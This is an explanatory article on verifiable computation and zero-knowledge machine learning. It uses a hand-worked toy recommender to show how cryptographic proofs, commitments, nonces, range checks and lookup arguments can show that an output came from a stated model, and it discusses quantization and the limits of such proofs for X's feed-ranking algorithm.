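# Verifiable computation and zkML: proving that a recommendation came from a stated model or optimizer

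## Checking a recommendation you cannot recompute

Verifiable computation, a field of cryptography and complexity theory, lets a party that runs a computation for someone else prove that the result is correct. The recipient can check the proof with far less work than the computation took. Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) applies these methods to machine learning models, usually while keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret. One use is to show that an output, such as a product recommendation or a paragraph of advice, came from a stated procedure run on stated inputs.

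When a service sells recommendations from a named model, the customer has only the provider's word that the model produced them. The customer cannot rerun the model because the provider keeps the weights private and the model may be too large for the customer's machines. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the customer of a hosted language model cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds other shortcuts the customer cannot detect, including skipped layers, a truncated context, a reduced reasoning budget and a cached answer to someone else's similar question, all of which save the provider money.

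Reading the answer more closely does little to show which model produced it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four open models from that of the same models with their weights stored at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, since a provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one.

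Audits of many answers do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, takes about 200 responses, measures how surprising each would be if the claimed model had written it, and flags the service if too many are unusually surprising. When one request in ten went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, and the verdict applies to the service as a whole, not to any single response.

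Some resellers do seem to substitute other models for the ones they name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a named model) run by unofficial services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's responses to chosen queries with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that fingerprints are probabilistic and that an unstable service can also lose accuracy, so neither result proves which model sat behind an endpoint. A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a particular answer, and the person checking it needs neither the model's weights nor a batch of samples.

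### A recommender small enough to do by hand

Take a recommender that describes each user by two numbers and each item by two weights. To score an item, it multiplies the user's first number by the item's first weight, does the same with the second pair, and adds. It recommends the item with the highest score. For the user (2, 1):

| Item | Weights | Score | Score using the first weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
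| A | (1, 3) | 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 | 2 |
| B | (4, 0) | 2·4 + 1·0 = 8 | 8 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2·2 + 1·2 = 6 | 4 |
| D | (0, 5) | 2·0 + 1·5 = 5 | 0 |

The recommendation is B. The last column is for a simplified model that ignores the second weight and so does half the multiplications. It also recommends B, so a user who sees only "B" cannot tell which model produced it. For a different user, (1, 2), the full model would pick D with a score of 10, while the simplified model would still pick B. That user could not notice the difference either, because they never see the full model's output.

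### The terms

The provider is the *prover*, which computes the four scores and supplies the proof. The user is the *verifier*, who checks the proof with much less work than computing the scores. This saves hardly any work with four items, but a great deal with forty million.

A usable proof system needs two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always prove a true claim. If B has the highest score under the stated weights, the provider's proof passes. *Soundness* means that, whatever the prover tries, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a very small probability, called the soundness error. If the provider falsely reports D as the winner for the user (2, 1), the verifier will almost certainly reject the proof.

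The *witness* is the private data that make the public claim true. If the public claim is "item B scores highest for the user (2, 1)", the witness is the eight weights and the intermediate values. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division in the same way, with the request and answer public and the model's parameters in the witness.

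A witness alone does not stop the provider from choosing weights after seeing the request. The provider could invent a weight row of (9, 9) for item D and truthfully prove that D wins under those weights. A *commitment* prevents this. It is a short string that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change them later. The provider publishes the string before the first request arrives, and every proof refers to it, so D's row stays at (0, 5).

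A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The user learns that B came first under the committed weights, and nothing more about those weights. The claim itself can still reveal information. If the provider published B's score along with each recommendation, the users (2, 1) and (1, 2) could pool their numbers and solve for both of B's weights, and no proof system would prevent it. Zero knowledge is optional, and Solberg's system does without it, which suits models whose weights are already public.

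### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Most of these proofs work in a *finite field*, which consists of the numbers 0 to p−1 for some prime p, with every sum and product reduced to its remainder after division by p. The toy recommender uses p = 97, so 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13, and 10 × 20 = 6. The number 96 acts as −1. Because 97 is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse, so division works too and nothing needs rounding. For example, 2 × 49 = 98 = 1, so dividing by 2 means multiplying by 49. The toy's scores are all below 97, so they are the same in the field as in ordinary arithmetic.

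Moving to a field helps because a nonzero polynomial in one variable over a field has at most as many roots as its degree, the highest power in it. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can therefore agree at no more than d points, since their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. A test that compares them at one random point from a field of p elements will fail to tell them apart with probability at most d/p. Verified-zkEVM's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean*, a collection of proofs written for a computer proof checker, includes this test and its error bound as a theorem.

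The scores show how it works. Write the true list 5, 8, 6, 5 as the coefficients of a polynomial:

P(x) = 5 + 8x + 6x² + 5x³

Suppose the provider wants to push item D, and swaps the scores of B and D. The false list 5, 5, 6, 8 gives

Q(x) = 5 + 5x + 6x² + 8x³

The difference Q(x) − P(x) is 3x³ − 3x, or 3x(x − 1)(x + 1), which is zero in the field only at x = 0, 1 and 96. At x = 10, P(x) is 59 and Q(x) is 22. A verifier who compares the two polynomials at one random point therefore catches the swap with probability 94/97, or about 97%. Comparing the lists themselves at one random position would catch it only half the time, because they differ in two of their four entries. If a list of a million scores had a single false entry, that check would find it one time in a million. The polynomial check is more likely to succeed because changing even a few entries changes the polynomial's value at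 nearly every point in the field.

An error probability of 3 in 97 is too high for real use. Checking two independent random points lowers it to about one in a thousand, but the usual remedy is a bigger prime. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the prime used in one of the systems below, the same swap would pass a check at a single random point about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The prover has to fix its list before the verifier draws the point. If the prover knew beforehand that the verifier would choose x = 1, the swap would pass every time, because reordering a list never changes its sum.

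The *Schwartz-Zippel lemma* extends this bound to polynomials in several variables: a nonzero polynomial of total degree (the largest sum of exponents in any term) at most d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p. For example, xy has degree 2. Modulo 97, it is zero whenever x or y is 0, which happens at 193 of the 9,409 possible points, and the lemma's upper bound is 194. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, proves the lemma by induction on the number of variables. Katz groups the terms by powers of the last variable and calls the highest power i. The coefficient of that power is a polynomial in the other variables of degree at most d − i, so it is zero at random values of those variables with probability at most (d − i)/p. If it is not zero, substituting those values leaves a one-variable polynomial of degree i, which has at most i roots and so is zero at a random value with probability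 at most i/p. These two bounds add up to d/p.

None of this yet saves the verifier any work. The verifier still needs the true value P(10), and computing it from the scores would mean running the recommender. Protocols such as GKR, which works backwards through a computation one layer at a time, let the verifier get that value from an untrusted prover with little computation.

### From interactive proofs to machine learning

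In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced interactive proofs to study a theoretical question: what can a weak verifier that uses randomness learn by questioning an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power? *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) applied the idea to everyday computing. It describes a market of Solvers and one small, trusted Checker, whose running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length, so that one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers". In earlier interactive proofs, the prover needed super-polynomial time even for fairly easy problems. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, presents the GKR protocol, in which an honest prover runs in polynomial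 time. For computations with few successive layers, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

The name "verifiable computation" comes from *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, a paper by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009) for the CRYPTO 2010 conference. In their scheme, a weak client sends inputs to untrusted workers and gets back each result with a proof, after a one-time preparation that takes about as long as the computation itself. Hardly anyone expected to run such schemes. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg recall that one family of proofs from the earlier theory would have taken thousands of years to generate and check, though by the time of their 2015 survey, trillion-fold speedups over naive versions were not unusual. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) built what they believed was the first such system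 for deep neural networks. It handled networks of three and four layers, and the client did between 8 and 80 times less work than it would have taken to run the network, but had to know the weights. Peng and colleagues later reviewed 27 representative studies up to August 2025, covering proofs of training and testing as well as of single predictions. By November 2026, Solberg could compare *Sable* with a system from Anthropic that hides the weights of a 400-billion-parameter language model.

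### Computed as claimed, or worth following

A proof of the kind described so far can show that a recommendation was computed as claimed, but not that it is a good recommendation.

Ghodsi and colleagues note in a footnote that their system can catch errors in running a model, but not the model's own mistakes. Their network read handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, so about six digits in every thousand would get a wrong label and a valid proof. Babai and colleagues similarly noted in 1991 that their Checker examines the computation as the user specified it, which may not be the function the user had in mind. Song, whose system covers language models that call outside tools, explicitly excludes checking whether the tools returned the truth.

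In the toy recommender, suppose that B's manufacturer paid for the 4 in B's weight row, and that a fair estimate would have been 1. With that weight, B would score 2 and the user (2, 1) would see C instead. But the committed row is (4, 0), so B wins and the verifier accepts the proof. A good recommendation can also lack a valid proof. An employee who knows the customer might overrule the model and send D, which might be exactly what the customer wanted, but the provider could not honestly prove that the model had chosen it.

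## Writing down exactly what is to be proved

"The stated model recommended B" is too loose to prove. A proof system needs a mathematical statement, and the provider can change anything the statement leaves out without invalidating the proof.

### The relation

Cryptographers write such a statement as a *relation*, a set of conditions that link public values to private ones. For a model, the public values are:

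- A, the architecture, meaning the sequence of operations without the weights
- C, the commitment to the weights
- x, the input
- y, the output
- s, the random seed, a number that settles every random choice in the run

Writing W for the weights and f for the function that runs the model, the provider proves:

there exist weights W such that Com(W) = C and f(A, W, x, s) = y

In the toy recommender, A is the rule "multiply, add, and recommend the item with the highest score". For the user (2, 1), x is (2, 1) and y is B. Nothing is random, so there is no seed. If item A has weights (a₁, a₂), item B has (b₁, b₂) and so on, the provider has to show that its eight weights open C and that

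2b₁ + b₂ ≥ 2a₁ + a₂, 2b₁ + b₂ ≥ 2c₁ + c₂ and 2b₁ + b₂ ≥ 2d₁ + d₂

With the real weights, these conditions become 8 ≥ 5, 8 ≥ 6 and 8 ≥ 5. They still don't settle ties. For the user (5, 4), B and D both score 20, so the provider could show whichever pays better and prove that it meets the conditions. A rule for ties, such as choosing the earlier letter, prevents this.

Suppose the commitment C were a plain hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can reverse directly. If every weight is a whole number from 0 to 5, there are only 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible tables, so a user could hash them all and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the provider mixes a random string r into the commitment, which becomes Com(W, r) = C, and adds r to the witness.

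The words "there exist" also make the statement weaker than it looks. A 256-bit commitment is far shorter than the weights of a large model, so many sets of weights share each commitment, and some of them would make D win. The user is protected because nobody can find a second set with the same commitment. The proof must therefore show that the provider knows suitable weights, a property called *knowledge soundness*.

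### Where the claim begins and ends

The provider can change which values are public and which are private. It might keep x private so that a regulator can check a recommendation without seeing the customer's history. It might also keep A private and publish only a commitment to it, but then the user learns only that the same unknown program ran each time.

A bigger choice is how much of the service f includes. Most services pick a list of candidates before the model runs and filter the results afterwards. If f covers only the scoring, the provider can drop B from the list and still correctly prove that C, with 6, has the highest score of the remaining three. With a language model, the provider can add a system prompt (a hidden instruction placed before the user's question) that tells the model to favor a sponsor's products. The proof will still pass unless the statement fixes the prompt.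 The provider can keep the prompt secret by committing to it. Software that edits the answer afterwards raises the same problem, so y should be the text the user receives.

Giza's *Moving Beyond Black Box Recommendations* (2025) describes a working example at Rekt News, a site that covers cryptocurrency hacks. A badge appears beside each recommended article, and the reader's browser checks a proof of about 32 KB. The algorithm turns every article into a list of numbers that give high weight to its distinctive words, then measures how similar the lists are. In the code Giza printed, the proof covers only the step from the finished lists to a table of similarities. It doesn't cover making the lists or choosing an article from the table, though the badge tells readers that the recommendation came from the known algorithm. Patient readers could redo both steps themselves, since the algorithm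 is open source.

### Who vouches for the input

If the provider records the user's preferences as (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), D wins and the proof is still valid. Users can spot the switch if they typed in the numbers themselves, but not if the provider assembled their profile from months of clicks.

One remedy is a digital signature from whoever collected the data. *Fighting AI-generated Audio with Attested Microphones and ZK-SNARKs* (Kang, 2023) described microphones that would sign each recording as it was made. A proof would then show that a published clip came from signed recordings through stated edits, without revealing the originals. No such microphones existed, so Kang and two colleagues signed three 30-second clips with cryptocurrency wallets instead. The program being proved hashes the private recordings, and the listener compares those hashes with the signed ones. A shop could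 similarly sign the purchase records that a recommender uses. The signature would identify who recorded the purchases, but the shop could still have recorded them wrongly.

### Nonces and seeds

A proof that B wins for the user (2, 1) stays valid for as long as the commitment does, so the provider can send it again next week. This is harmless with the toy recommender, because the same weights and input always give B, but it matters if the model makes random choices or if each accepted proof triggers a payment. The usual defense is a *nonce*, a random string used only once. The user sends it with the request, and the relation includes it among the public values, so a proof made for one nonce fails with any other. The provider must then make a new proof for each request, but it can attach the new nonce to saved results instead of running the model again.

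The provider can cheat more subtly when the recommender uses randomness. Suppose the toy recommender picks each item with probability proportional to its score. The scores add up to 24, so the seed can be a number from 0 to 23: 0–4 gives A, 5–12 gives B, 13–18 gives C and 19–23 gives D. A provider that wants to sell D can set the seed to 20 and produce a valid proof that the committed weights and this seed give D. Even if the provider has to draw the seed at random, it can keep drawing until it gets D, then show the user only that run and its valid proof. One draw gives D about 21% of the time, and ten draws give D at least once with probability 1 − (19/24)¹⁰, or about 90%.

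The two sides can prevent this by choosing the seed together. The provider commits to a number, say 20, and then the user sends one, say 15. The seed is their sum modulo 24, which is 11, and the recommendation is B. Neither side knew the other's number when it chose its own, so neither could control the result. But the provider still learns the result first and could pretend that the connection failed whenever the recommendation is not D. Users would notice only if they counted failed requests.

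Anything else the provider can vary freely works like a free seed. If the statement doesn't fix the system prompt, the provider can try a thousand prompts and keep one that makes the model recommend D.

### A commitment is not a name

In *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023), Jason Morton, a mathematician who founded a company in this field, says these proofs show people that "the model that they think is running is the one that's running". That holds only if people know which commitment belongs to the model they have in mind, and they can't tell from the commitment itself, which is a meaningless string of characters.

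The provider of the toy recommender could commit to the weights (1, 0), (4, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0) and advertise them as the full model. The architecture would match and every proof would pass, but these weights give exactly the scores of the simplified model that ignores the second weight.

Someone therefore has to connect the string to the model. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, compute the commitment (given r, if there is one) and check that it matches the string. If the weights are secret, an auditor with access to the files can compute the commitment and publish it with the model's name. Further proofs can link a commitment to training data or test scores. The commitment also has to appear where all customers can see it, or the provider could give some of them the commitment to a cheaper model.

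### Twitter's ranking algorithm

On March 31, 2023, Twitter (now X) published the code that picks posts for its "For You" feed but withheld the trained models to protect users' privacy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that without the models, nobody could run the code to find out why a particular tweet had appeared. The code also lacked the formula that combines predicted likes, replies and retweets into one score, because Twitter adjusted it often and stored it elsewhere. The company published the formula separately.

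In April 2023, Kang and three colleagues proposed that Twitter commit to its ranking model and give users proofs of the results. The public values would be the commitment, the input features for a given user and tweet, and the output. They posted three sample proofs, using a stand-in model because Twitter's weights were secret. Checking one took 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop.

The output in those proofs is a set of probabilities, such as the chance that the user will reply to the tweet. The proofs do not cover how Twitter found the tweet, which tweets it filtered out, or how it used the probabilities. Narayanan found that the ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, and the proofs would not cover this step either.

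Kang and colleagues noted that the other components would need proofs of their own. They also suggested a spot check for censorship, in which a user who suspects that Twitter is hiding a tweet asks for proofs of its score and of the scores of tweets in the feed. If the missing tweet scores higher, something other than the ranking model kept it out. The check works only for tweets that the user already knows about, and it relies on input features that Twitter supplies. Kang told Weiss that with such proofs auditors could "tell with certainty" that Twitter had done the right thing. That claims too much for a proof of one stage, though Kang also said that the proofs were not a panacea.

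X published a new algorithm on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reported. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is adapted from the language model Grok. According to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the release omitted Phoenix's parameters and the weight of each predicted reaction in the final score. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that the source code is less informative than before because preferences once visible in it are now in the trained model.

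In its May 15 update, X (2026) documented the whole pipeline and added a small version of Phoenix that outsiders can run. The table shows what X could change unnoticed if it proved only Phoenix's predictions.

| Stage of the feed | What X could change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Collect the user's history | Give Phoenix the wrong history |
| Find candidate posts | Leave a post out of the search |
| Filter before scoring | Drop a recent post as too old |
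| Predict likes, replies, blocks and other reactions | Nothing, since the proof covers this stage |
| Combine the predictions into a score | Use weights other than the published ones |
| Adjust for repeated authors and accounts the user does not follow | Push down an author who appears only once |
| Select the highest scores | Skip a post |
| Filter after selection | Remove a harmless post as spam |
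| Insert advertisements | Favor one advertiser |

Björn Roberg reports in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the May code did not compile when he tried to build it, and that a file defining more than sixty values, including the scoring weights, was missing. X supplied the working weights and the code of its visibility filters on August 13, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. An anonymous guide to that release, *What's missing*, lists Phoenix's live weights and the advertising auction among the parts still unpublished. X also gave users a file, described by Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, that shows how the ranking system had affected their posts, but users cannot verify that the file is accurate.

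The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reported that Musk, who owns X, promised in July that outside reviewers could confirm that the public code matches what runs on X's servers. Such a review would show only what was running at the time, and X keeps changing its ranking weights. One commentator, Mick, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. A proof of X's ranking would therefore have to specify the version of these weights as well as the model.

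Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, had asked for much more in December 2025. His post, which appears in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for ZK-Proofs in Social Media*, proposes proving "every decision made by the algorithm" and publishing the code one to two years later. Ideally, a blockchain would also record the time of every post, like and repost, so that the platform could not lie about its inputs. In the relation, f would cover every row of the table, x would come from a public record, and A would stay hidden until the code was published. Until then, users could know that the platform was following the rules it had committed to without knowing what those rules were.

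### A standard format: ERC-7992

ERC-7992, a draft standard from Ethereum, fixes a format for these statements so that programs on a blockchain can check them. The owner of a model registers several hashes, including one of the weights and architecture together, and receives a model number. To check an answer, a program calls

verifyInference(modelId, inputCommitment, output, proof)

The call fails if the proof does not match. Here modelId stands for A and C, inputCommitment for x, and output for y. The draft recommends putting a nonce in the input commitment when a proof should count only once. The call has no field for a seed. A developer could put the seed in the input commitment too, but would have to decide who chooses it.

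The owner can replace the hashes behind a model number, so the draft advises users to record the hashes as well as the number. It does not require anyone to confirm that a registered model is what its owner calls it. In place of the cryptographic check, the draft's sample code has a dummy function that accepts every proof. This function receives the hash of the verifying key (the data needed to check proofs) but not the hash of the weights. Replacing just this function would tie the check to the weights only if the verifying key depended on them.

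### Questions to put to any statement

- What are the first and last steps that the proof covers?
- Who published the commitment, and who confirmed that it belongs to the model people know by that name?
- Do all customers see the same commitment, and how do they learn of a new version?
- Who supplied each part of the input, including the candidate list and any system prompt?
- Is the output in the proof exactly what the user received?
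- Does the proof include a nonce that the user chose for this request?
- Who chose the seed, and could they have known the answer first?
- How many requests ended without an answer?
- What can the provider still change without invalidating the proof?

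## Turning a model into arithmetic that can be checked

The function f in the relation has to run in a finite field, where a proof system can check additions and multiplications directly. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent, and they round after almost every operation. They also compute exponentials, square roots and maxima. Proving what a model computed therefore requires rewriting the model first.

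Proving the floating-point version directly is possible but very slow, because each operation needs its own checks of the exponent and the rounding. Integers with a fixed scale avoid these checks. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) estimates proving times for one of the 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. For a single input token (a word or piece of a word), proving just the block's matrix multiplications would take about 34 hours in floating point and 95 seconds in integers. The paper extrapolates the 34-hour figure from eight output columns of each matrix, but integers would still be much faster even if that figure were ten times too high.

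Floating point also makes the claim itself hard to define precisely. Unlike integer sums, floating-point sums can depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg notes that a model's results change with the order of such sums, the program that runs them and the number of requests the server handles together. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. An honest provider could therefore run the same model twice and get two answers.

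### Fixed-point numbers

The usual solution is *quantization*, which replaces the model's real-valued numbers with integers of limited size. The simplest version is fixed-point encoding, where the provider multiplies every number by an agreed scale and rounds. With a scale of 16, 0.31 becomes 4.96, which rounds to 5, and 0.44 becomes 7.04, which rounds to 7. These integers stand for 5/16 and 7/16.

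The provider multiplies 0.31 and 0.44 by 16 and rounds the results to the integers 5 and 7. Their sum is 12, which stands for 12/16. Their product is 35, which stands for 35/256 because both factors were scaled by 16. To return to the original scale, the provider divides 35 by 16 and drops the remainder of 3. The result is 2, which stands for 2/16, or 0.125, while the exact product of 0.31 and 0.44 is 0.1364.

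Division in the field doesn't produce a whole-number quotient and a remainder. Modulo 97, 35 divided by 16 is 81, because 81 × 16 leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 97. So the provider does the ordinary division outside the proof and adds the quotient q = 2 and the remainder r = 3 to the witness. The proof then shows that 35 = 16q + r, which takes one multiplication and one addition.

That equation alone doesn't prove that q is correct, because the provider can find an r to fit any q. For example, q = 3 works with r = 84, since 48 + 84 = 132, which is 35 modulo 97. The proof must also include a *range check* showing that r is between 0 and 15. Even then, a system could accept the false claim that q = 8 and r = 4, because 128 + 4 is also 132. Limiting q to 0 through 5 prevents this, since 16q + r is then at most 95 and cannot wrap around.

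One way to do a range check is to write the number in binary. For r = 3, the provider supplies the four digits 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the proof shows that 1 + 2·1 + 4·0 + 8·0 = 3. It also shows that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Four binary digits can represent at most 15, so r can't be larger than that. This method adds four hidden values for every remainder, and a large model has billions of remainders, so most recent systems use the lookup arguments described below.

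Real systems usually round to the nearest integer by adding half the scale before they divide. They also add up a row of products before rescaling, which saves work but produces large sums. Sable, Solberg's system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Its longest sums have 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers and stay below 537 million, so they can't wrap around. Yoon and colleagues warn that a single product of two integers wider than 16 bits can overflow a field of this size. The prover then has to split each integer across several field elements, which sharply increases the prover's work.

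### Proving that B ranks first

A finite field has no ordering that is consistent with its arithmetic. In the toy field of integers modulo 97, for example, 96 is the largest number but also acts as −1. Range checks, which prove that a value lies within a set interval, make comparison possible.

For the user (2, 1), item B scores 8 and the others score 5, 6 and 5. B leads them by 3, 2 and 3, and the provider proves that each lead lies between 0 and 15, so it doesn't have to sort the items. If the provider claimed that A came first, A's lead over C would be 5 − 6 = −1, which appears as 96, and its lead over B would be 5 − 8 = −3, which appears as 94. Both are out of range, so the proof would fail.

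The same check can enforce the rule that ties go to the earlier letter. The proof subtracts 1 from the winner's lead over any earlier item before checking the range. For the user (5, 4), B and D both score 20. B can win because its lead over the later item D only has to be at least 0. If the provider picks D, the proof fails because 0 − 1 = 96, which is outside the range. Sable uses this method to prove that a language model chose its highest-scoring token, comparing it with every other token in a vocabulary of 152,064.

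The range must also be wide enough for honest results. For the user (0, 5), D scores 25 and B scores 0, so an honest provider could not show that D's lead is at most 15. Widening the range to 0–48 fixes this case. The range can't be any wider in the toy field, because 49 and −48 are the same number there. Similarly, rare inputs in Sable push an intermediate value out of its range, and the prover then has to abort.

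### Lookup arguments

A *lookup argument* proves that every value in a list appears in a fixed table. For B's leads, the list is 3, 2, 3 and the table holds the numbers 0 to 15. Many systems use LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022. It turns each value a into the fraction 1/(X − a) and adds the fractions up. The prover also counts how often each table entry occurs in the list. Here 2 occurs once, 3 occurs twice and the other entries don't occur at all, so

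1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) = 1/(X − 2) + 2/(X − 3)

The left side is computed from the list, and the right side from the table and the counts. If the list contained 96, which is not in the table, the left side would include the term 1/(X − 96), whose denominator is zero at X = 96. No term on the right has that denominator, so no choice of counts could make the two sides equal for every X.

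The verifier tests the equation at one random X, chosen after the prover has fixed the list and the counts. At X = 10, the fractions are 1/7 = 14 and 1/8 = 85, because 7 × 14 and 8 × 85 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Each side then comes to 14 + 85 + 14 = 113, which is 16 modulo 97. If the list is false, multiplying out the denominators leaves a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 18, so the two sides can agree at no more than 18 of the 97 points. Sable draws X from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes the chance of missing a false list negligible.

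The prover also has to prove that it added up billions of fractions correctly, which is itself a large computation. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) uses the GKR protocol for this. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, using a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd), then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one fraction is left. Each step uses only additions and multiplications. For a single-column table, the counts are the only extra data the prover has to commit to.

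LogUp works only if the list has fewer than p entries. In the toy field, where 97 equals zero, 97 copies of the false value 96 would add up to 97/(X − 96), which is zero, so they would not affect the check. Solberg's largest proof for Qwen2.5-32B makes about 720 billion lookups with a prime of 2.1 billion, so Sable splits them into 726 chunks and keeps separate counts for each.

### Softmax and other functions

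A table can also store a function, with an input and its output in each row. Language models use *softmax* to turn scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

Take the recommender's scores of 5, 8, 6 and 5. The provider subtracts each score from the highest, which gives gaps of 3, 0, 2 and 3, and finds each gap in a table of 16·e^(−gap), rounded to the nearest integer:

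| Gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 16 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The entries for the four items are 1, 16, 2 and 1. They add up to 20, so B's share is 16/20, or 80%. Exact softmax gives 81%. The provider can prove the division by 20 with a quotient and a remainder, as before.

To check a pair such as (3, 1), the verifier picks a random number β after the prover has fixed its pairs, and both sides turn each pair (x, y) into the single number x + βy. LogUp then works as it did for single values. With β = 30 and arithmetic modulo 97, the pair (3, 1) becomes 33, which matches a row of the table, while the false pair (3, 16) becomes 95, which matches none. The table also stops the provider from understating the highest score. If the provider used 6 instead of 8, B's gap would be −2, which is 95 modulo 97, and the table has no row for that gap.

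Sable works the same way, with an exponential table of 8.4 million rows. It stacks all its fixed tables, including those for range checks, into one table of 67 million rows, with a tag in each row to distinguish the functions.

Tables work badly when the inputs vary greatly in size. Many language models repeatedly divide a list of values by its root mean square, a step called RMSNorm, which needs the function 1/√x. Yoon and colleagues gave this function a table of 65,536 evenly spaced entries. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ran from 0 to about 65,461, so the entries were almost 1 apart and 66% of the inputs fell on the entry for zero. With tables of this size for every nonlinear function, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold. Giving RMSNorm alone a table of 16.8 million entries brought perplexity back to normal. Enlarging every table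 would slow down proving. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two other tables by the same factor in the small model GPT-2, the whole proof took 2.6 times as long.

Sable avoids the problem with a table of only 49,152 entries for 1/√x. It multiplies or divides the input by 4 until the result lies between 16,384 and 65,535, then looks up that result in the table. Since √(4x) = 2√x, each factor of 4 in the input changes the answer by a factor of exactly 2, which is easy to correct afterwards.

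### The proved model is the quantized one

Suppose the original model scores two items at 0.502 and 0.498. Multiplied by a scale of 16, these become 8.032 and 7.968, which both round to 8. The tie goes to the item with the earlier letter. If that is the item with 0.498, the provider can prove a recommendation that the original model would not have made. With a scale of 256, the scores round to 129 and 127, so the item with 0.502 is recommended, but closer scores can still tie.

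A provider that runs the original model but proves the quantized one will sometimes have no valid proof for its answer. Solberg's solution is to serve the quantized model, so that the proof covers what users receive. However, this model differs slightly from the one users know by name.

Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text, and the two ranked the same next token first 86.3% of the time. Two 8-bit versions of the kind providers use to save money matched the original 95.5% and 93.9% of the time. Many of the disagreements did little harm, since the integer version predicted the actual next token 60.4% of the time and the original 62.0%. Converting to integers lowered the score from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

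Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which also proves inference on an integer version of a language model. Solberg reports that the integer model's top-scoring token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Nobody ran FlashProve's integer model on tests like MMLU, so it's unclear how much these differences affect its answers.

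How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on which numbers the provider shortens. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that 8-bit weights raised perplexity by no more than about 20%, but 8-bit activations (the intermediate values) raised it more than tenfold in most of the models. Those models needed at least 12 or 14 bits for activations. Sable can use 8-bit inputs to its matrix multiplications, probably because it chooses a new scale for each row of activations and proves that it chose correctly. It also mixes the values beforehand to spread out unusually large ones. Yoon and colleagues mostly used one scale per matrix, fixed in advance from eight sample passages.

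Extra precision adds little proving time as long as the numbers still fit in the field. In three sizes of GPT-2, proving time hardly changed between 8 and 16 bits, because the number of operations stayed the same. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy for its proofs of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. Larger models may not keep their accuracy, since the 16-bit tables that did almost no harm to GPT-2 ruined several models with 7 billion parameters or more.

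Song objects to any integer version of a model, because commercial services run in floating point and their answers will sometimes differ from the integer model's. Song's alternative leaves the service and its model unchanged. The provider records its floating-point work, then proves that randomly chosen blocks of it are correct to within rounding limits the provider committed to in advance. Errors in the other blocks can go unnoticed.

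### Designing the model for the proof

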